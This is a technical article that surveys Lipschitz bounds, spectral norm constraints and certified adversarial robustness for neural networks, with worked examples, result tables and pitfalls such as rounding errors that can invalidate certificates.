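The optimizer mattered as much as the method. Weight decay and spectral normalization both reached a lower loss at a lower bound with Muon than with AdamW. Under AdamW, only the spectral hammer, which doesn't guarantee that norms stay within its limit, gave a competitive balance between loss and bound.

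For seven methods under Muon, the most accurate CIFAR-10 networks compared as follows:

| Method | Hidden layer's norm during training | Accuracy relative to weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | at the target | within 1 point |
| Orthonormalization | at the target | within 4 points |
| Spectral soft cap | below the target | within 1 point |
| Spectral hard cap | below the target | within 1 point |
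| Weight decay | below its ceiling | (baseline) |
| Spectral hammer | above the target, approaching it near the end | within 4 points |
| Shrinking only the top singular value | no target set in advance | within 4 points |

This version of spectral normalization gives matrices exactly the target norm because it also scales up those below the target, while the caps only reduce singular values.

Spectral normalization and the two caps had the lowest loss for a given bound. Their most accurate networks used limits of 5 or 6 per layer. The CIFAR-10 sweep didn't include a limit of 1 for these methods, so it doesn't show how they compare at the tight limits a deep network would need for a certificate.

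Newhouse and colleagues also compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same accuracy, about 45%. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Under adversarial attack, the Muon network kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew.

These bounds measure vectors by their root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, an RMS bound is √(3,072/10), or about 17.5, times the ordinary l2 bound. The two networks' l2 bounds are therefore about 0.87 and 435. On the scale of the networks' inputs, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.82 for the first and 0.0016 for the second.

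The actual radii probably differ by less than this factor of 500, because the first network gave the correct class a lower average probability on unperturbed images, which suggests smaller margins. A much lower bound is possible at the same accuracy, but the networks differ in both optimizer and method, so we can't tell which change produced it.

### Language models with a Lipschitz bound

A standard transformer has no finite bound, so Newhouse and colleagues changed the architecture before limiting the weights. They removed the normalization layers, scaled down the attention calculation, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of a block's input and output.

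On Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29. A published baseline had a loss of 1.47, even though it was larger and trained for more steps. The baseline used AdamW and may not have been carefully tuned, so the bound may not explain the lower loss.

At 145 million parameters, on text from the internet, a small bound was much more costly:

| Network | Limit per layer | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
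|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 | 34.8 | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 | 36.2 | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5 | 160 |

Accuracy here is the share of next tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly. Matching the baseline required a limit of 16 and four times as many training tokens.

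A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful certificate. Even with a margin of 1,000, the certified radius would be below 10⁻²⁶¹, far smaller than the gap of about 10⁻⁷ between single-precision numbers near 1.

The bound is so large because it multiplies worst cases that may never occur together. With a limit of 16, the calculation assumes that each feedforward block can enlarge the activations about tenfold, which compounds to a factor of about 10¹² over the network's twelve blocks. The bound for an attention layer grows with the square of the activations' size. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, however, the largest activation was only 160. The network's true sensitivity is therefore probably far below the bound, but measurements on sample text can't prove it.

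Even the bound of 10 allows large changes in individual scores, because it limits only the RMS change across the scores of about 50,000 possible next tokens. If only one token's score changes, it moves by √50,000, or about 224, times the RMS change. An RMS change of 0.01 in the input embeddings could therefore, in principle, move one score by more than 22.

With the limits, the network trained stably without the usual normalization layers, while the same architecture without the limits diverged. Stable training here doesn't require a small bound for the whole network, or even exactly enforced layer limits, since the runs with spectral normalization were stable even though their layer norms exceeded the limits.

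### From Lipschitz bounds to certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. It also depends on the margins, so it can't be calculated from accuracy and a Lipschitz bound alone.

For example, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, report accuracy and bounds for a new penalty, but no certified accuracies. They compare it with GloRo, which multiplies spectral norms, and LipDiff, which solves a larger optimization problem to get a tighter bound:

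| Images | Method | Accuracy (%) | Reported bound | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New penalty | 83.13 | 13.58 | 1,102 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77 | 35.45 | 5,520 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipDiff | 80 | 14.82 | 2,777 | 60.05 |
| ImageNet | New penalty | 63 | 65,464 | 1,533 | 5.41 |
| ImageNet | GloRo | 35.5 | 195,633 | 2,157 | 5.28 |
| ImageNet | LipDiff | 66 | 52,546 | 29,648 | 116.8 |

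The new penalty is fast and uses little memory. But if its bounds are correct, certifying an l2 radius of 36/255, a common threshold for CIFAR-10, would require a margin of 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 13,000 on ImageNet. A trained classifier could plausibly have a margin of 2.7, but not 13,000 unless its scores were enormous.

The penalty's bounds also need checking. For each layer, the method learns a number τ that should be at least the squared spectral norm, and penalizes violations only within a small random subspace of the layer's inputs. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, √τ bounds the norm with high probability at convergence. However, they choose the subspace once, before training, so training can move the large singular values toward directions that the subspace covers poorly. For example, if the matrix is diag(1, 5) and the subspace contains only the first direction, the penalty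 responds to a norm of 1, while the true norm is 5. This case is extreme, because a random subspace is unlikely to miss a fixed direction completely.

Pethick reports certified radii for SwiGLU blocks on an artificial ten-class task. In one version of the task, limiting both the spectral norm and the row lengths gave a median radius 1.2 times that of Muon with a spectral limit alone, at 70% accuracy, and raised the highest accuracy from 77.1% to 79.3%. In another version, where the network that generated the labels used only eight rows of each matrix, the two methods did equally well. An extra limit is useful only when it suits both the architecture and the task.

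Two recent designs for certified image classification make their layers orthogonal, so that every singular value is 1. Block reflector orthogonal layers compute the weights from a free matrix V with linearly independent columns:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

W reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the output has the same l2 norm as the input. For example, if V is a single column with entries 1 and 1, W has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Unlike Björck's method, the formula needs no iterations. Applying it to each frequency matrix of a circular convolution makes the whole convolution orthogonal.

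LipNeXt instead updates its matrices directly on the set of orthogonal matrices, as manifold Muon does. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which keep the l2 norm unchanged if the features wrap around at the edges. Neither design needs a penalty coefficient tuned to produce a norm of 1.

### When the bound must hold at every step

A certificate for a trained classifier depends only on its final weights. In some other uses, letting a norm exceed its bound during training does harm that a later correction can't undo.

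Some GANs are trained with a critic, a network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. If the critic's Lipschitz constant is 1.2 instead of 1, the critic can overstate the distance by up to 20%. Dividing a single final estimate by a valid upper bound on the constant corrects this. But the generator learns from the critic's gradients at every training step. If the norms of the critic's layers drift, the size of those gradients can drift too, and correcting the critic at the end doesn't change what the generator has already learned.

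Private training adds random noise to the gradients so that the trained network reveals little about any one example. The noise must be scaled to the largest gradient that one example can produce, so the usual method clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum size. Newhouse and colleagues cite work that uses Lipschitz networks to avoid this clipping.

For a linear layer, one example's weight gradient is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The Frobenius norm of the weight gradient is ‖δ‖₂‖x‖₂. The norms of the later layers bound ‖δ‖₂ if the loss has a known Lipschitz constant. The norms of the earlier layers bound ‖x‖₂ if the network's inputs have bounded norm and the layers have no biases.

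Suppose each of twenty layers has norm 1.05 instead of 1. The gradient for one layer depends on the norms of the other nineteen, so it can be about 2.5 times (1.05¹⁹) as large as the noise was calibrated for, and the privacy guarantee for that step fails. A penalty can work here only if the code computes a true upper bound on the gradient's size before each step and adjusts the noise to match.

The third case is a layer that a network applies repeatedly to its own output. Pethick studies language models that work this way and mix the encoded input u back in at every iteration:

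z ← βu + (1 − β)T(z)

Here T is the repeated layer and β is the weight on the input. If T has Lipschitz bound L, each iteration multiplies the distance between two states by at most q = (1 − β)L. The loop is certain to converge if q is below 1, that is, if L is below 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.5, this limit is 2.

If L is 1.8, q is 0.9, and at most about 0.5% of an initial difference remains after 50 iterations. If L is 2.1, q is 1.05, and the difference could grow more than elevenfold in the same number of iterations. A small change in the input can also have a larger effect as L approaches the limit. With β = 0.5 and L = 1.8, changing both the input and the starting state by ε can move later states by up to 5ε, compared with at most ε if L is 1 or less.

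The bound matters during training because these models save memory by computing gradients through only the last H iterations. Pethick proves that the resulting error is at most Bq^H/(1 − q), where B limits how strongly one iteration depends on the weights. With β = 0.5 and L = 1, eight iterations keep the error below 0.008B. At L = 1.8, the same guarantee requires 68 iterations. The guarantee fails if q reaches 1.

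### Where a penalty is enough

If the aim is better accuracy on new data, practitioners can choose between a penalty and rescaling by comparing validation accuracy, and neither method has to meet an exact norm. The results of Gouk and colleagues favor trying rescaling first for VGG networks and trying both methods for wide residual networks. A penalty can also be enough to improve resistance to attacks, as long as nobody presents the attack results as a guarantee.

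A penalty can produce a certified classifier if the final norms are close enough to the target. Suppose five layers each have a measured upper bound of 1.1 instead of 1. The product is 1.61, so the certified radii are 38% smaller than at norm 1 with the same margins, which may be acceptable. With fifty layers the product is 117, and the radii would be less than 1% of their intended size. The case for a method that fixes the norms is therefore stronger for deeper networks, unless the penalty is as accurate as the one Delattre and colleagues used on ResNet18.

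## Issuing a valid certificate for the trained weights

The calculation behind a certificate is the same after a penalty, after projection or after ordinary training.

### The procedure

For l2 perturbations there are five steps:

1. Fix the exact weights that will run, in their final number format. Any averaging, pruning or quantization has to come first.
2. Fold each batch normalization layer into the linear layer before it.
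3. Compute an upper bound on the norm of every remaining linear layer, for example by Gram iteration, and find the Lipschitz constants of the activations and pooling layers.
4. Multiply these numbers to get L. In a residual block, add 1 to the product for the inner chain first.
5. Run the network on each input and divide the margin M by √2 L.

For l1 or l∞, step 3 uses the absolute column or row sums, and step 5 divides by L or 2L.

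Once its statistics are fixed, batch normalization subtracts a mean μᵢ from channel i, multiplies the result by sᵢ = γᵢ/√Varᵢ, and adds a learned shift βᵢ. Varᵢ includes the small constant that the software adds. If the preceding layer has weight row wᵢ and bias bᵢ, the combined layer has

wᵢ′ = sᵢwᵢ and bᵢ′ = sᵢ(bᵢ − μᵢ) + βᵢ

Tsuzuku and colleagues also suggest bounding such pairs jointly. The two layers can be folded together only if no activation lies between them. In residual networks that apply batch normalization, then ReLU, then a convolution, the batch normalization layer therefore needs its own bound, the largest |sᵢ|.

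Input scaling also counts as a layer. Many image networks divide pixel values by a standard deviation before the first convolution. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the division magnifies every perturbation fourfold, so a radius of 0.4 at the first convolution corresponds to 0.1 in the original pixel units.

### A penalty-trained network with ten layers

Suppose a plain ReLU network has ten layers. Its training penalty had a target norm of 1, but every layer ended at 1.1. For an image with a margin of 1.5, the two possible calculations give:

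| Norms used | Bound L | l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| The target, 1 | 1 | 1.5/√2 = 1.06 |
| The true norms, 1.1 | 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59 | 1.5/(√2 × 2.59) = 0.41 |

The radius of 1.06 is invalid, but 0.41 is valid even though the network missed its norm target. If each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layer's output changes, a perturbation just larger than 0.41 can flip the prediction. Certifying a radius of 0.5 in this network requires a margin of 1.83, not the 0.71 calculated from the assumed norms. Using upper bounds 0.3% above the true norms lowers the valid radius only from 0.41 to 0.40.

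The methods from earlier sections differ in how much they guarantee before this calculation. In the table, c is the target, κ the weight-decay coefficient and b the largest possible norm of an optimizer update:

| Approach | Before training | During training | After training | Still to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | nothing | nothing, though norms tend to fall | nothing | an upper bound for every layer |
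| Rescaling by an unconverged estimate | nothing | a norm near c, with an unknown excess | the same | an upper bound for every layer |
| Exact projection | norm at most c if the initial weights are projected | norm at most c after each projection, possibly more in between | norm at most c if projection came last | a check for rounding |
| Reparameterization with a valid formula | norm at most c | norm at most c | norm at most c for the weights the formula produces | an upper bound if the formula uses power iteration or stops early |
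| Optimizer with bounded steps and weight decay | norm at most b/κ if the initial weights meet it | norm at most b/κ after such a start | the same | the initial norms and b, or an upper bound on the final weights |

Every row also needs the activation constants, the batch normalization layers and the margins. Measuring the layers' norms can give a larger certified radius even when a method guarantees the limit. If ten layers with a limit of 1 have actual norms of 0.95, using the measured values makes every radius 1.67 times as large.

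### Why rescaling afterward doesn't help

Dividing every weight matrix in the ten-layer network by 1.1 brings the bound down to 1, but in a plain ReLU chain it leaves every certified radius unchanged.

The reason is that ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive number a. Suppose we divide the weights of layer i by aᵢ and its biases by the product a₁a₂…aᵢ. The biases need the full product because the layer's input has already shrunk. The layer's output is then smaller by exactly the same product. With A = a₁a₂…aₙ, the final margin is M/A and the bound is L/A, so

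(M/A)/(L/A) = M/L

In the example, the margin falls from 1.5 to 0.58 and the radius stays at 0.41. Dividing the weights without adjusting the biases would give a different function, which might make different predictions.

MaxMin and max pooling have the same scaling property as ReLU. Tanh and GELU don't, and neither does a residual block, because dividing its weights shrinks the output of its inner layers but leaves the skip connection unchanged. Dividing the weights of a network with any of these last three components changes the function it computes, so its accuracy and margins need testing again.

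Hard enforcement helps by changing what the network learns. Without a limit, training can lower the loss on correctly classified images by scaling up the weights, which raises the margin and the bound together. Under a fixed limit, training has to increase the margin without raising the bound.

### Training on the computed bound

Another approach, Lipschitz-margin training from Tsuzuku and colleagues, puts both the margin and the bound into the loss. The user chooses a radius r. At each step, the code estimates L for the current weights, adds √2 rL to the score of every class except the correct one, and applies the usual loss.

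Suppose the correct class scores 3, its closest rival scores 1.5, and L is 2.59 as before. With r = 0.3, the rival's score rises to 2.60 and the correct class still wins. With r = 0.5, it rises to 3.33, so the loss treats the image as misclassified. Training can lower the loss by increasing the margin or reducing the norm of any layer, and no layer needs its own target. Tsuzuku and colleagues use one round of power iteration per step, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. They warn that if r is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is stable but useless as a classifier.

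Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, developed a related method called GloRo. It adds an extra class, which means that the network can't certify its prediction. If class j has the highest ordinary score, the extra class's score is

the largest value of yᵢ + rLᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Lᵢⱼ bounds how fast the difference between the scores of classes i and j can change. During training, the extra class is never the correct answer, so the ordinary classification loss rewards predictions that are both correct and certified. A variant of the loss has a coefficient λ that balances the two goals.

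Leino and colleagues compared GloRo with ordinary training. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, classified correctly under a PGD attack, and both classified correctly and certified:

| Images and l2 radius | Training | Unperturbed | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.2 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | GloRo | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
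| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Ordinary | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | Ordinary | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |

The ordinary MNIST network resisted most attacks at radius 0.3, but its bound was too large to certify any of its predictions. On CIFAR-10, using GloRo lowered ordinary accuracy by almost nine percentage points and increased the time per epoch from 1.8 to 6.9 seconds. After training, certifying the entire test set took 0.4 seconds.

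Training on the bound can also make it tighter. For GloRo's CIFAR-10 network, the product bound was 15.8 and the true Lipschitz constant was at least 11.0. The bound was therefore at most 1.44 times the true constant, compared with about 40 times for the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured.

Leino and colleagues also proved that if local Lipschitz constants, which apply only near each input, can certify a finite set of points, then some function can certify the same points with a single global constant. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a function, or that the product of its layer norms will be close to its true constant.

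Neither training method guarantees a particular L. GloRo saves time by reusing the power iteration vector from one training step to the next, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting estimate may not be an upper bound. They consider this harmless if a true upper bound is computed after training. For that final calculation they run power iteration to convergence, but it approaches the norm from below, so the result is still not a guaranteed upper bound.

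*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses a simpler version for networks that combine data compression with protection against transmission errors. It adds λg(L) to the loss, where g is a function of the product bound. The penalty only makes the networks less sensitive. A separate method certifies how much the output can change by tracking the possible range of values through the layers.

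### Repairing a network that missed its target

The simplest repair is to report the true product of the layer norms. The ten-layer network keeps its accuracy and gets a radius of 0.41 for the example image. If enough images have a useful radius, no other change is needed.

A second option is to clip the singular values once. Unlike dividing whole matrices, clipping can improve the ratio of margin to bound. Two extreme cases, which ignore activations and biases, show the range of outcomes. If an image's margin depends only on directions whose singular values are already below 1, the margin stays at 1.5 while the bound falls to 1, so the radius rises from 0.41 to 1.06. If the margin depends only on directions with singular value 1.1, it shrinks as much as the bound does, and the radius stays at 0.41. Clipping can also change predictions, so the clipped network needs a full test of its accuracy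 and margins.

If clipping lowers accuracy too much, training can continue for a few epochs with a projection after every step. The network may then recover accuracy and develop larger margins within the limit. As in any projected training, the last operation has to be a projection, and the batch normalization statistics have to be final before it.

Anyone choosing between these options by certified accuracy should compare them on validation images and keep the test images for the final figure.

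### Changes that invalidate a certificate

Several common changes can invalidate a certificate without causing an error message or a visible loss of accuracy:

- **Averaged weights.** A bound for the last weights doesn't cover a deployed average, and the margins differ too.
- **Quantized weights.** Rounding a 512×512 matrix to multiples of 0.001 moves each entry by up to 0.0005. In the worst case, this raises the spectral norm by 0.256. Recomputing the norm fixes this part of the problem, but quantized activations add further rounding. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, cite work showing that verifiers for floating-point networks don't necessarily work for quantized ones.
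- **Stale norms.** An upper bound computed before the last training steps may be too low for the final weights.
- **Wrong padding.** The norm for circular padding can be below the norm of the zero-padded layer that actually runs.
- **Unbounded attention.** Multiplying the norms of a standard attention layer's weight matrices doesn't give a bound.

Underestimated norms can also affect published certificates. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine norm-limited convolutions with random filters and random noise. They certify an l2 radius of M/4 for a network with an intended bound of 2.

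The paper describes two ways to estimate a convolution's norm: an exact Fourier calculation for circular padding, and power iteration with five rounds, or two for random filters. It states that rescaling by either estimate ensures a norm of at most 1, but power iteration can't guarantee this. The training details allow either method, so any certificate that used the five-round estimate must be recalculated.

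The radius M/4 leaves some room for error. The general formula gives M/(2√2) for a bound of 2, so the certificate would remain valid up to a bound of 2.83. But the CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-110, and an average excess of about 0.3% in each of its 110 layers would use up this room.

Dhar and colleagues also state that a stack of blocks, each with bound 2, has bound 2, although two such blocks can have a combined bound of 4. Their training algorithm compensates by scaling down the last layer until the estimated product is at most 2. This shrinks the margins by the same factor, so it can't enlarge a certified radius. With 100 blocks at bound 2, the margins would shrink by a factor of about 10³⁰. A useful certificate from this method therefore needs block bounds that are valid and far below 2.

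### Rounding and verified certifiers

The proof behind a certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round both the certificate calculation and the network's scores.

Jin and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit these errors. Their method finds the direction in which a prediction changes soonest, then tries many slightly different perturbations whose computed length is just within the certified radius. It broke certificates for more than half of a set of random linear classifiers. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 100 hidden units, a standard verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 perturbation sizes at which the researchers had already found an adversarial example.

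Many of these violations are tiny. When Jin and colleagues counted only perturbations whose true length was within the radius, the attack's success rate for random linear classifiers fell to around 5%. The certificates they attacked were also exact or nearly exact, while a product bound is usually looser.

The error in a computed radius depends on the network and the data, so subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a reliable fix. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the attack still worked after they reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value. The lower end of the final range is a safe radius. When they used it, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

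Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports a flaw in GloRo's code that was found using the rescaling invariance. The test repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the last layer, which left the true product bound essentially the same.

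GloRo's power iteration, however, avoided division by zero by adding 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before dividing by it. After about 15 halvings, a layer that starts at norm 1 is small enough for this addition to matter, and its estimated norm then falls below the true one. The code reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

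At every radius, the same code certified any input whose class scores were all equal, even though a tie has a margin of zero. A certifier therefore has to require a margin strictly greater than √2 Lr.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. It uses exact fractions and Gram iteration, and adds an allowance for the error whenever it drops digits. On a GloRo-trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's own code. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.30 percentage points. Converged power iteration can therefore give almost the same results for networks trained in good faith, and the proof matters most when someone else supplies the weights. The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases and took 19 hours to compute the CIFAR-10 network's bounds.

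It also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray tested whether this assumption matters. For three networks trained with GloRo and run with ordinary rounding, false certificates existed, but only at radii of about 10⁻⁶ or less. A search at the usual radii found no false certificates for test images.

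An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then cancelled it with biases in the output layer. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound, so the certificates hardly changed. But rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and the search found false certificates for 24 test images at a radius of 0.3. The network's accuracy was still 98.33%.

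A larger L can't fix this, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier instead requires

M > Lᵢⱼr + E₀ + E₁

for every rival class i of the predicted class j, where M is the margin over that rival. E₀ bounds the rounding error in this margin for the original input, and E₁ bounds it for every input within radius r. Both terms are necessary because the measured margin may be too high at the original input and the margin at a perturbed input may be too low.

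The table shows the percentage of test images that were correctly classified and certified, using 32-bit numbers. In the last column, the certifier reduced its worst-case allowances by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment:

| Images and l2 radius | Ignoring rounding in the network | Including rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
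| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

CIFAR-10 lost the most because its inputs are long vectors compared with the perturbations, and the worst-case rounding error grows with the size of the input. The method also computes the norms in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven allowance for rounding, which took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. With 16-bit numbers, the certifier couldn't certify any predictions.

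The certificate must also match the hardware and software that run the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the precision or order of a computer's arithmetic and change their behavior in response (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Murray's rounding bounds cover any order of addition, but they assume a specified number format and rounding rule, so a change to either requires a new certificate.
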